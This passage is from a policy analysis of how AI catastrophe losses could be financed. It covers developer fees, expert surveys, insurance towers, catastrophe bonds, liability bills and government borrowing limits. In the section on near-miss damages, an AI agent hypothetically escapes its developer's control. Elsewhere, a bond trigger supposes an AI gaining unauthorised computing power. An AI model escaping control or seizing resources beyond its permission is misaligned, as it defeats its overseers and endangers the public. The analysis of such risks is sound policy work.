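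The government could be that lender. In 2009 the Treasury lent General Motors about $30 billion so it could keep making cars in bankruptcy, using money Congress had approved for the financial crisis. Britain has a standing procedure for failed energy suppliers. When Bulb, which supplied about 1.5 million homes, collapsed in November 2021, a court appointed administrators and the government financed them until they sold the business to a competitor a year later.

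Speed would matter even more in resolving a failed AI developer than a failed bank. Travis Hill, who heads the FDIC, has compared a failed bank without a buyer to a "melting ice cube", as American Banker reported in *FDIC resolution shift favors speed; critics warn of costs*. An AI developer could lose value faster, since its researchers can leave for competitors in a week and its models fall behind within months. A regulator would need to know beforehand where the company stored its models, who else could legally run them, and which customers could not manage without them.

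It might also be wrong to keep the service running. Insured deposits are safe once another bank holds them, but a defective model is still defective when another company runs it. If the model had caused the disaster, officials would have to choose between leaving hospitals without a tool they depended on and keeping a dangerous system running. They could ask a competitor to take over the customers if its own model was safe and it had enough spare computing power.

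A rescue can save a business without compensating the people it harmed. When General Motors came out of bankruptcy, the new company took on claims from accidents after the sale, while people hurt in earlier crashes had to claim against what was left of the old one. Likewise, under the FDIC's system for failed banks, depositors are paid first and other unsecured creditors typically lose everything.

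Congress could give victims the same priority as depositors. In the earlier example of a bankrupt developer with $131 billion in cash, the victims collected about $33 billion of the $100 billion they were owed. If the law ranked them ahead of the suppliers, they would collect the full $100 billion at no cost to taxpayers. The suppliers would probably respond by demanding collateral or payment in advance, so Congress would have to limit both.

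## Backstops proposed for AI

The levies described above would collect money after a disaster. Researchers and insurers have also proposed schemes that would commit money, or charge companies for the risk, before one happens. No government has adopted any of them for AI catastrophes.

### Charging developers for the risk

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the American government indemnify AI developers, which means paying the damages they owe, for disasters too large for private insurance. Any developer training a model above a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fees would match the expected harm:

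Yearly fees = chance of the disaster in a year × its cost

For a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, developers would together owe $1 billion a year. Trout suggests basing each fee on "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. In the simplest version, a developer responsible for 30% of the year's total would pay $300 million.

| Estimated yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | Total yearly fees | Share of $150 billion industry revenue |
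|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 0.7% |
| 1% | $10 billion | 7% |

The fee is meant to solve the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, a company with $5 billion in assets had no financial reason to pay for a $30 million safety measure. A fee based on the whole $100 billion risk would fall by $50 million if the company adopted the measure, so it would pay for itself.

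The scheme does much less to finance compensation. Trout would spend the fees on public purposes such as safety research, so the government would have to borrow after a disaster. Even if it saved $1 billion a year and earned 4%, it would have only $56 billion after 30 years, less than 6% of the loss. Trout sets no cap, so in principle the state would cover all four illustrative losses and taxpayers would pay nearly all the cost.

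The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group, supported this work. Trout has since joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. According to a disclosure on Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), AIUC did not fund the research behind it.

### Paying experts to be honest

Developers would have a strong incentive to argue that the risk was tiny, but they also know the most about their own models, so Trout would include them in a yearly survey of experts. He would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

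Officials could wait centuries to learn whether a 0.1% estimate was right, so the truth serum compares the experts with one another. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

Score = log₂(share who gave the answer ÷ share the group predicted)

Suppose officials ask 100 experts whether the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is above 0.1%. The group predicts that 20% will say yes, but 40% do, so everyone who said yes scores 1. Everyone who said no scores about −0.4, because only 60% gave that answer and the group expected 80%.

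Experts have an incentive to answer honestly because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Those who privately believe the risk is high tend to expect more "yes" answers than the group as a whole predicts, so "yes" seems to them the answer most likely to be more common than predicted. This only works if they expect most of the others to be honest too.

Developers would still be tempted to lie. A developer paying a $300 million fee would save $6 million if its low answers cut the estimate by 2%. Officials could offer larger rewards for honest answers, or leave a developer's answers out when setting its own fee. Under the second rule, a developer that understated the risk would cut only its competitors' fees. Developers would still gain if they all understated it, so Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent.

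The truth serum makes experts answer honestly, but their estimates can still be wrong or differ from each other. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 5%. The average is about 0.5%, which would make the fees $5.1 billion, while the median is 0.01%, which would make them $100 million. Trout says existing studies fit the theory but researchers need to do more tests.

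If he set the fee by asking experts only how dangerous a model of a given size is, careful and careless developers of same-sized models would pay the same fee. To reward care, the survey would have to cover each company's safety work, which outside experts know much less about.

Some of the revenue would match developers' own spending on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing:

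Total funding = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $20 million. If one developer gave the full $5 million, the government would add nothing. Public money would therefore go to research that several companies found useful, as long as they did not secretly agree to back each other's projects.

### Insurers, then developers, then the state

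Most other proposals start with private insurance. The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, which AIUC led, sketches a tower of coverage for AI in which insurers pay first, followed by an industry mutual and catastrophe bonds, and then the government. Its authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and of OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim. They call the tower's proportions illustrative and do not give amounts for its layers.

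Besides money, the government could give insurers summaries of classified test results that no private evaluator could produce, such as how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the September 2026 CSIS paper on AI insurance, wants Congress to prepare a similar structure and build it in stages. Officials would first collect data on AI incidents and identify what insurers have excluded, because a backstop designed without that information would be badly calibrated. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private bodies to verify AI systems, paid for the research. Allen also recommends licensing such bodies, and a member of Fathom co-wrote the AIUC-led report.

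Allen describes private insurance of roughly $500 million, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, then the government. He attributes these figures to the AIUC-led report, apparently by mistake. In that report, $500 million is the insurance layer for nuclear plants, and the low tens of billions is the level at which losses would strain private insurers.

Allen wants the law to define in advance what triggers federal money. Congress would specify the qualifying failures of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other products build on), the minimum combined losses, and the official who certifies them. He doesn't propose a loss threshold. A trigger based on model failure could leave out misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may be working as its developer built it.

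Suppose the insurers in such a tower provide $500 million and five developers each pledge $4 billion to the pool. In the three larger losses, suppose also that the developer at fault goes bankrupt and cannot pay its pledge.

| Illustrative loss | Insurers | Other developers and the one at fault | Government, if it pays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $0 |
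| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $16 billion | $83.5 billion (84%) |
| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $16 billion | $983.5 billion (98%) |
| $10 trillion | $0.5 billion | $16 billion | $9.98 trillion (99.8%) |

A tower of this size would work well for the $10 billion loss, which a rich developer could probably pay for anyway. For the larger losses, it would consist mostly of a government promise to pay.

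Legal scholars had made similar suggestions earlier. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson 2025) proposed government-backed insurance modelled on the nuclear scheme. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposed using the industry pool for frequent, smaller losses and federal reinsurance for catastrophes. Under that plan, developers might owe even less after a $100 billion loss.

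### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, make the fullest case for the industry mutual. All three work for AIUC. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. They say a mutual would investigate its members' incidents, enforce safety standards and pool money for research, because every member would lose money if one of them caused a disaster.

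Developers might not join a mutual insurer voluntarily. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes one way to push them, shared residual liability, under which the other leading developers must pay whatever the developer at fault cannot. If that developer could pay only $5 billion of a $100 billion loss, four others splitting the rest equally would owe $23.75 billion each. That risk would make them want to check on one another, and they might set up a mutual insurer for protection, as many large American law firms have done. But a bill that size could also bankrupt the smaller developers, leaving victims without the full $100 billion.

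Trout has also suggested requiring each leading developer to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government would make insurers provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

Companies that own the body that polices them have a conflict of interest. Courts usually judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so five developers acting together could reduce their liability by keeping the common standard low. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

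### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money they had invested would go towards claims instead of back to them.

Investors would want to earn several times their expected loss, because nobody knows the true odds. If they expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand another four to six times that, the return is:

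Yearly return = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Even $500 million would cover only 5% of the $10 billion loss, 0.5% of the $100 billion loss and almost none of the two larger losses. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At $5 billion, it would cover half of the $10 billion loss and 5% of the $100 billion loss.

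With bonds, the money is already there when the disaster happens, but this advantage makes them expensive. At the same rates, $100 billion of bonds would cost developers $10 billion to $14 billion every year, whether or not anything went wrong. A levy to repay $100 billion over ten years would cost about the same each year, but would be charged only after a disaster.

The trigger determines how soon victims could be paid. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, could release money at once, but it might release money when nobody had been hurt, or fail to release it when thousands had been. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments about which company was at fault, but it would weaken each company's reason to be careful. Developers with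 better independent safety ratings would pay investors less, to restore that incentive.

AI disasters would probably also lower the price of technology shares, so the bonds would lose money at the same time as investors' other holdings. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk was higher than developers assumed. It might equally mean that investors could not judge the risk.

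### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages to charge AI companies for the risk of a disaster. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $1 million of damage before engineers stop it, and a jury decides that the escape had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from that risk is $100 million, so the developer would pay $100 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million for the actual damage. If the developer could expect ten such escapes for each one-in-10,000 risk of disaster it took, courts would have to divide the $100 million among them to avoid overcharging it.

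The jury's guess matters as much here as the experts' estimates do in Trout's scheme. If the jury put the odds at one in 1,000, the award would be $1 billion. Trout thinks courts would make these estimates inconsistently and without much of the available information. He also thinks companies might respond by hiring better lawyers, and that such awards might be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual damages, and here they would be 100 times.

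Weil's approach has an advantage over a survey because the penalty depends on what a particular company did. But it would not pay for any of the four illustrative losses. The punitive damages would go to whoever suffered the near miss, leaving the company with less money if the catastrophe came later.

### China's insurance reserves

The Chinese government is encouraging insurers to cover AI, mainly so that businesses will adopt it faster. According to CSIS, four agencies issued 20 guidelines on science and technology insurance in March 2026. The guidelines named AI as a priority and called for a national system of risk reserves, with pilots in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew about 44% in 2025, six times as fast as the industry overall.

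Allen contrasts this with American insurers' retreat. But the AI policies that the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover complaints about copyright, reputation and the use of someone's image, which would hardly matter after a disaster that killed 3,000 people. Allen gives no size for the reserves, so we cannot tell how much of any illustrative loss they would cover. The state's control of PICC probably matters more, because the Chinese government would find it hard to let its own insurer default on claims.

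### Subsidies and careless companies

Critics of backstops worry about moral hazard, and about companies keeping the profits from AI while taxpayers bear the losses. Supporters reply that taxpayers already carry this risk through the implicit guarantee, and that a formal backstop at least lets the government charge for it.

That reply depends on how well the price reflects the risk. The old federal indemnity for nuclear plants charged operators based on their maximum power output, so a company could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. The federal flood insurance programme charged many homeowners too little for decades. It owed the Treasury more than $20 billion in 2025, even though Congress had cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

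If the chance of a $1 trillion loss is 0.1% a year, the government's layer in the tower above is worth about $980 million a year to the industry and its potential victims. Allen says his backstop would cost nothing if the private market develops well, because it would never trigger. But a free promise of that size is a subsidy even in years without a disaster. It makes lending to developers safer and gives them less reason to spend on safety.

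Conditions on cover could help if somebody enforced them. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Allen thinks this happened because insurers could not see what their customers were doing, and that licensed verifiers would fix the problem. Weil replies that developers would choose and pay the verifiers, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis.

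AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Allen points out that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would require verifiers to hold public licences and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but companies could still drop a verifier that kept failing them in its checks. An insurer has a better reason to be strict, at least up to the limit of its policy.

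### Setting a price without data

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Allen's proposed database of incidents would fill only part of the gap. A thousand reports of chatbots inventing refund policies would help an insurer price the next such incident, but would help very little in estimating the chance of a $1 trillion loss. Last year's incidents may also be a poor guide to next year's, since Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

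Trout's survey would supply the probability needed to set a fee, and the proposal by Carpenter and colleagues to have insurers estimate the losses from imagined disasters would supply the size of the loss. Neither figure would be reliable, but a government that waits for reliable ones charges nothing in the meantime. Trout proposes giving the programme an expiry date or making private companies bear more of the risk over time, so that Congress could correct early mistakes.

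### Bills that limit liability

Legislators have shown more interest in audits and liability than in a backstop. The most generous proposal for developers was Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, subject to other conditions (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage (PPC Land, 2026).

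Under the Illinois bill, the families of 50 people killed by an AI failure could have sued under the ordinary rules, but the families of 3,000 would have had to prove recklessness or intent. A developer would therefore probably have owed less for the larger disaster. The nuclear scheme also limits liability, but it guarantees victims about $16 billion in return, whereas the Illinois bill offered them no fund.

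OpenAI backed the bill, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Weil called it "pretty indefensible" in an interview with Fortune (2026). The AI law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 was a different bill, SB 315. It requires large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

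Other states would give legal advantages to developers whose systems pass an outside check. Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in August 2026, would presume that a verified developer was not liable for the kind of harm the verifier checked for. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer committed intentional misconduct or deceived the verifier. California's SB 813 would offer a similar safe harbour. Connecticut has enacted a milder version, a voluntary pilot that starts in July 2027 and lets courts give weight to a verification.

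States could compete to attract AI companies by weakening their liability rules, which would leave more of each loss to victims and to the federal government. Congress could stop this with a national standard, but a weak one would create the same problem in every state. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, relies mainly on audits and fines. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years.

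Federal policymakers are also divided over lawsuits. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In November the White House's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose problems (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Easing liability for damages would leave victims to bear part of their losses, whereas easing only government penalties would do victims little harm and might give insurers the data they lack.

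Democrats plan many more AI bills when they take control of Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). If those bills make developers liable for more harm without requiring insurance or creating a backstop, victims of a very large disaster will have stronger claims against companies that still cannot pay.

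## How much a government could borrow

Most of the schemes described so far end with the government borrowing. A levy on AI developers repays money that the state has already paid out, and the insurance tower sketched above leaves the Treasury with 84% of a $100 billion loss and nearly all of any larger loss. Compensation for victims of a very large disaster therefore depends on how much a government can borrow and at what interest rate.

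Governments rarely pay off their debts. They replace old bonds with new ones, and lenders accept this as long as the debt does not grow much faster than the economy. Economists therefore track the debt ratio, which is government debt divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year.

### The debt equation

Four things change the debt ratio from one year to the next:

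Next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) − primary balance + one-off shock

The primary balance is the government's revenue minus its spending on everything except interest, so it is negative when there is a deficit. Growth includes inflation, because inflation raises GDP in dollars while old debts stay the same. The one-off shock is the amount the government borrows for a disaster.

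The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts US federal debt at $32.1 trillion, or 100.6% of GDP, at the end of the 2026 fiscal year. Its figures for 2027 imply an average interest rate of 3.45%, growth of 4.4% and a primary deficit of 2.3% of GDP:

100.6 × 1.0345 ÷ 1.044 + 2.3 = 102.0

The office's own projection is 102.1%. Growth slightly outpaces interest that year, so the whole increase comes from the primary deficit.

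The equation also gives the primary balance that would keep the debt ratio steady:

Stabilising balance = debt ratio × (interest rate − growth rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate)

Interest costs will rise as the government replaces old low-interest bonds. By 2036 the office's figures imply an average interest rate of about 4.0%, with economic growth averaging 3.9%. At those rates the United States would need a primary surplus of 0.1% of GDP to keep its debt stable relative to GDP, and it has a primary deficit of about 2.6%. Closing that gap would take about $845 billion a year, equivalent to raising everyone's federal income tax by 31%. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) want larger changes, worth about 4% of GDP, to put the debt on a falling path, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Staff Urges U.S. Fiscal Changes Equal to 4% of GDP* (2026). So the United States would face any disaster with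 its debt already rising.

### The United States after each loss

Suppose Congress borrowed the full amount of each illustrative loss at the end of fiscal 2026. The extra debt would raise interest rates, because the Treasury would have to persuade investors to hold more of its bonds. Economists at the Congressional Budget Office have estimated that each percentage point added to the debt ratio raises rates by about 0.02 percentage points. The last column shows how much the yearly budget would have to improve, beyond the $845 billion, to hold the debt ratio at its new level.

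| Illustrative loss | Share of GDP | Debt ratio afterwards | Extra budget effort each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 100.6% | $0.2 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 100.9% | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | 3.1% | 103.7% | $21 billion |
| $10 trillion | 31% | 131.9% | $264 billion |

The United States could easily afford the first three. Even the $264 billion is only about a tenth of federal income tax revenue, and a tax rise of that size would be painful but conceivable.

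The $10 trillion accounts for only about $10 billion of that effort, because the interest rate on it barely exceeds the growth rate. The other $254 billion arises because the government would pay 0.63 points more interest on its entire debt. The total therefore depends heavily on the 0.02 estimate, which is based on much smaller changes in debt than a 31-point jump. If the true effect were twice as large, the yearly effort would be about $520 billion.

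These figures also assume that the government never pays down the new debt. Returning to the old debt ratio over 30 years would take about $340 billion a year at today's prices, even if interest rates did not rise.

The government would probably borrow less than the full loss. Compensating for the 500,000 deaths at the September 11 fund's rate would cost $1 trillion, the amount in the third row.

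### The same dollars in Spain and Estonia

A faulty AI model could do as much damage in a smaller country as in the United States. Spain produces about $2 trillion a year, and the IMF's April 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* projects its government debt at 98% of GDP. Estonia produces about $50 billion a year, and its government debt is roughly a quarter of GDP. The table uses the same interest and growth rates as the American table.

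| Illustrative loss | Spain's debt ratio afterwards | Spain's extra yearly effort | Estonia's debt ratio afterwards | Estonia's extra yearly effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 99% | 0.01% of GDP | 45% | 0.2% of GDP |
| $100 billion | 103% | 0.1% of GDP | 225% | 8.9% of GDP |
| $1 trillion | 148% | 1.5% of GDP | 2,025% | Impossible |
| $10 trillion | 598% | Impossible | 20,025% | Impossible |

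Spain could probably borrow $100 billion, and might manage $1 trillion if lenders stayed calm. Estonia could borrow $10 billion, but only because it owes so little now. It could not borrow $100 billion, because servicing that debt would take a primary surplus above 4% of GDP, which few rich countries have sustained for long.

The table may understate how hard it would be for Spain and Estonia to borrow. The 0.02 estimate comes from American data, and lenders to either country would worry about default much sooner than lenders to the United States. Neither country has its own currency, which makes a default more likely. If the company at fault were American, neither government could easily recover the money by taxing the AI industry.

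### Fiscal space and fiscal fatigue

Fiscal space is the room a government has to add debt before lenders refuse or the debt grows without end. Economists measure it as the distance between today's debt ratio and an estimated limit. When interest exceeds growth, a rough version of the limit is:

Debt limit ≈ largest primary surplus the government can sustain ÷ (interest rate − growth rate)

If a government can sustain a surplus of 3% of GDP before interest payments, and the interest rate on its debt exceeds its growth rate by 1.5 percentage points, its debt limit is about 200% of GDP. If the difference widens to 2 points, the limit drops to 150%, a reduction equal to half a year's output.

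In *Fiscal Fatigue, Fiscal Space and Debt Sustainability in Advanced Economies* (2011, final version 2013), Ghosh, Kim and colleagues used governments' past behaviour to estimate the largest surplus. Using data on 23 rich countries from 1970 to 2007, they found that governments usually raise taxes or cut spending as their debt grows. But this response weakens once debt reaches 90% to 100% of GDP, and reverses at around 150%. They call this fiscal fatigue. Voters and politicians will accept only so much austerity, so beyond some point they can no longer control the debt.

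Lenders anticipate this, and their reaction lowers the limit. Suppose an investor can earn 4% safely and thinks there is a 5% chance that a government will default and repay only half. The investor needs about 6.7% to lend to that government. The higher rate adds to the deficit, which makes default more likely, which raises the rate again. Above a certain level of debt, no interest rate is high enough to compensate lenders, and the government can no longer sell new bonds to repay old ones. In the model of Ghosh and colleagues, the extra interest appears only shortly before this point, so a debt can look safe until the government is close to being unable to refinance it.

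In their model, the limit also drops when investors start to fear larger shocks, even if none happens, because bondholders lose money if a government's finances collapse but get nothing extra if those finances turn out better than expected. An implicit guarantee for AI could therefore make it harder for a government to borrow before any disaster. If investors came to believe that a $10 trillion catastrophe was likely and that the state would pay for it, they might lend less or charge higher interest straight away.

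The estimates have a mixed record. In 2011 Ghosh and colleagues judged that Greece, Italy, Japan and Portugal had the least fiscal space. Greece defaulted the next year and Portugal needed a rescue, but Japan still borrows without trouble, even with gross debt above 200% of GDP. The method also has to assume that countries that had never had high debts would behave like those that had.

### A moving limit for the United States

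The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?* (2023) estimates the American limit differently, as the level of debt at which no feasible tax on wages could cover the interest that investors would demand. It puts that level at about 200% of GDP. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers described this as an outer bound that relied on favourable assumptions, and considered 175% more plausible. They think Japan can owe more because Japanese households save more and buy the government's bonds.

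The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?* (2026) raised the outer bound to 210% of GDP because American households' wealth, excluding Treasury bonds, had grown faster than the economy. Under that bound, the United States could borrow about $35 trillion more, and the largest illustrative loss would use less than a third of that. With a limit of 175%, it could borrow about $24 trillion more, and the same loss would use two-fifths.

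*Researchers put a number on how much debt US can carry* (Lewistown Sentinel, 2026) reports that, on its present course, the country would reach the limit around 2051, or 2045 if health costs grow faster. The researchers think investors already assume that Congress will eventually fix the budget, and that bond markets would unravel much sooner if investors stopped believing it. The Congressional Budget Office projects a slower rise in the debt ratio, to 175% in 2056. Borrowing $10 trillion now would take the ratio to 132%, a level the office projects for about 2040.

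Interest rate forecasts change faster than any of these dates. During the pandemic, Money and Banking's *Fiscal space has limits too* gave good reasons to expect interest rates to stay below economic growth, which would have made large debts cheap to carry. By September 2026, the average ten-year borrowing rate in the G7 countries was more than a percentage point above its February level, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Data Show U.S. and France Face Fiscal Strain Without a G7 Ranking* (2026). If the American government's average rate rose permanently by one percentage point, stabilising its debt would take another $310 billion a year, even without a disaster. That is more than the extra effort needed after the $10 trillion loss.

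### The legal debt ceiling

Congress also sets a legal ceiling on federal debt, which it raised to $41.1 trillion in July 2025. The ceiling is largely unrelated to how much debt lenders would accept. It applies to a larger figure than the $32.1 trillion above because it also counts several trillion dollars that one part of the government owes another.

This larger figure, gross debt, was $38.6 trillion in February 2026, according to the House Budget Committee (2026). With deficits of about $1.9 trillion a year, perhaps $1 trillion of room would be left under the ceiling at the end of 2026. Borrowing to cover the $10 trillion loss would exceed the ceiling at once, and borrowing to cover the $1 trillion loss might.

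If the federal debt reached its legal ceiling, the Treasury would have to stop adding to it until Congress voted, even if investors were eager to lend. Congress has always acted in time, but in 2011 it waited so long that Standard & Poor's lowered the country's credit rating. The ceiling did not restrict borrowing during the pandemic because Congress had already suspended it until July 2021 for unrelated reasons. A law creating an AI backstop could exempt disaster borrowing in advance, which would cost nothing and remove one cause of delay.

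### What earlier surprises cost

A state's promise to cover AI losses would be a contingent liability, a cost it bears only if a certain event happens. Governments already have many, including guarantees for banks, state companies and local authorities. In *The Fiscal Costs of Contingent Liabilities*, Bova, Ruiz-Arranz and colleagues (2016) collected more than 200 cases of such liabilities coming due between 1990 and 2014.

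The average cost was 6% of GDP, and the largest bank rescues cost up to 40%. For the United States today, those shares would be $1.9 trillion and nearly $13 trillion. The $1 trillion loss is therefore smaller than the average, and some states have taken on costs that were larger, relative to GDP, than the $10 trillion loss would be for the United States.

Bank rescues are an imperfect guide to how much a government could borrow to compensate victims. Many of the countries in the data are small or middle-income, so their bills were modest in dollars and foreign lenders could help. A government that rescues a bank also gets shares and loans that it can sell later, but it gets no assets in return for compensating bereaved families.

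Such surprises also tend to come in bad times. In a summary for VoxEU, Bova and colleagues reported that government debt rose by about 15% of GDP around these events, more than twice their average direct cost, and remained at the higher level. They found that countries with strong public institutions could expect costs about 30% below the average.

Banking crises show the same pattern. The standard database, kept by the economists Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia, covers 151 crises from 1970 to 2017. In rich countries the median rescue cost about 7% of GDP, while public debt rose by about 21%. Most of the difference came from recessions, which cut tax revenue and raised spending on the unemployed.

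Ireland is the most alarming case because its finances had looked healthy. Its government debt was only 24% of GDP in 2007, about the same as Estonia's now. In September 2008 ministers guaranteed about €440 billion of the banks' debts, more than twice the country's annual GDP. Rescuing the banks cost about €64 billion, or 40% of GDP, and this and a deep recession raised government debt to about 120% of GDP by 2012. By November 2010 private investors had become so wary of lending to Ireland that it had to borrow from other European governments and the IMF, which agreed to lend it €67.5 billion.

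A $10 billion loss in Estonia would be half the size of Ireland's bank rescue, relative to each country's economy. Part of Ireland's mistake was promising an unlimited amount before anyone knew how much the banks had lost. A government in the first days of an AI disaster would feel similar pressure to promise to pay everyone in full.

### Borrowing for Covid-19

The pandemic is the closest precedent for the largest loss. American government debt, including that of states and cities, rose from 109% of GDP in 2019 to 133% in 2020 on the IMF's measure. Britain's debt rose by 20 percentage points of GDP and Japan's by 22. The American deficit was 14% of GDP in 2020 and almost 12% in 2021. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion of relief.

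Rich governments can borrow close to a quarter of GDP in a year without a crisis, but in 2020 they did it under unusually good conditions. The United States paid less than 1% on ten-year bonds for most of that year. Interest on $10 trillion would be $90 billion a year at 0.9%, and $410 billion at the 4.1% that the Congressional Budget Office forecast for 2026.

Central banks also bought much of the debt, and the Federal Reserve alone added more than $3 trillion of Treasury bonds. It has since been reducing its holdings, so private investors have to buy more of the new debt and of the bonds that replace old ones. The IMF notes that the Treasury has also come to rely more on bills that fall due within a year. This exposes the Treasury to a sudden rise in rates, because it has to refinance its debt more often.

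Borrowing by many countries at once did not raise interest rates in 2020, because frightened households saved more and central banks bought government bonds. Such borrowing might well raise rates after an AI disaster that left people with less income to save.

### Britain's bond market in September 2022

A government can have trouble borrowing even when its debt is far below any estimated limit. On September 23, 2022, the British government announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, under 2% of GDP, without an independent forecast or a plan to pay for them. It was also about to borrow heavily to hold down energy bills. Interest rates on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days.

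The rise was self-reinforcing. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to gilts. When gilt prices fell, the funds' lenders demanded cash, and the funds raised it by selling gilts, which pushed prices down further. On September 28 the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts. It needed to buy only £19 billion and later sold those gilts at a profit. The government abandoned most of the tax cuts, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation less than a month after the budget.

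British debt was about 100% of GDP, close to the American level today. Investors reacted less to the plan's size than to its permanence and the lack of any explanation of who would pay for it. This is somewhat encouraging for disaster compensation, which a government pays once. A government that announced a levy or tax along with the compensation could probably borrow more easily than one that promised to pay whatever claims were made.

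A similar spiral could happen in the United States. The IMF warns that hedge funds using large amounts of borrowed money now play a critical part in the Treasury market, and that a jump in volatility could force them to sell. The dealers who traditionally absorbed such sales have not grown as fast as federal debt. An AI disaster could cause such a jump.

### Disasters that cut the state's income

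The tables above assume that the economy carries on as before, but a large disaster would cut tax revenue just as the government needed to borrow.

The federal government collects about 17.5% of GDP. If output were 5% lower for three years, it would lose about $280 billion a year in revenue, or $840 billion in all. That is almost as much as the $1 trillion loss, before counting unemployment benefits. The ratio of debt to GDP would also rise from 100.6% to about 106% because GDP had shrunk.

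The effect could be proportionally worse for a smaller disaster. If $100 billion of direct damage cut output by $3 trillion, in line with the warning from Trout and colleagues, the Treasury would lose about $525 billion in revenue, over five times the direct damage. A government would have good reason to spend a lot on keeping insurance available and businesses open, even if none of that money went to victims.

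### When the share market depends on AI

An AI disaster would hit the sector behind much of the recent growth in American share prices and output. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that leading AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns after ChatGPT's launch, and that AI investment accounted for more than a percentage point of American growth in 2025. When share prices fall, capital gains tax revenue falls quickly. Federal receipts from the tax fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com boom ended.

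The Penn Wharton researchers raised their estimate of the debt limit from 200% to 210% of GDP because household wealth had grown. AI shares make up a large part of that wealth, so an AI disaster that lowered share prices could reverse the growth and bring the limit back down.

The IMF has modelled a loss of confidence in AI's productivity that cuts American share prices by 20%, about half the fall after the dot-com boom. Without this shock, it estimates a 5% chance that world government debt will exceed 117% of world GDP in 2028. The shock raises that 117% figure by 2.4 percentage points. That is manageable, but the scenario includes no deaths, no victims to compensate and no damaged infrastructure.

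In October 2026 the IMF listed falling AI asset prices, systemic cyberattacks and a sudden rise in borrowing costs among the main risks to the world economy (李, 2026, *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高，财政整顿迫在眉睫*). A single AI disaster could plausibly cause all three. The IMF also expected American governments to borrow 8.5% of GDP in 2026, up from 7.1% in 2025, even though the economy was growing.

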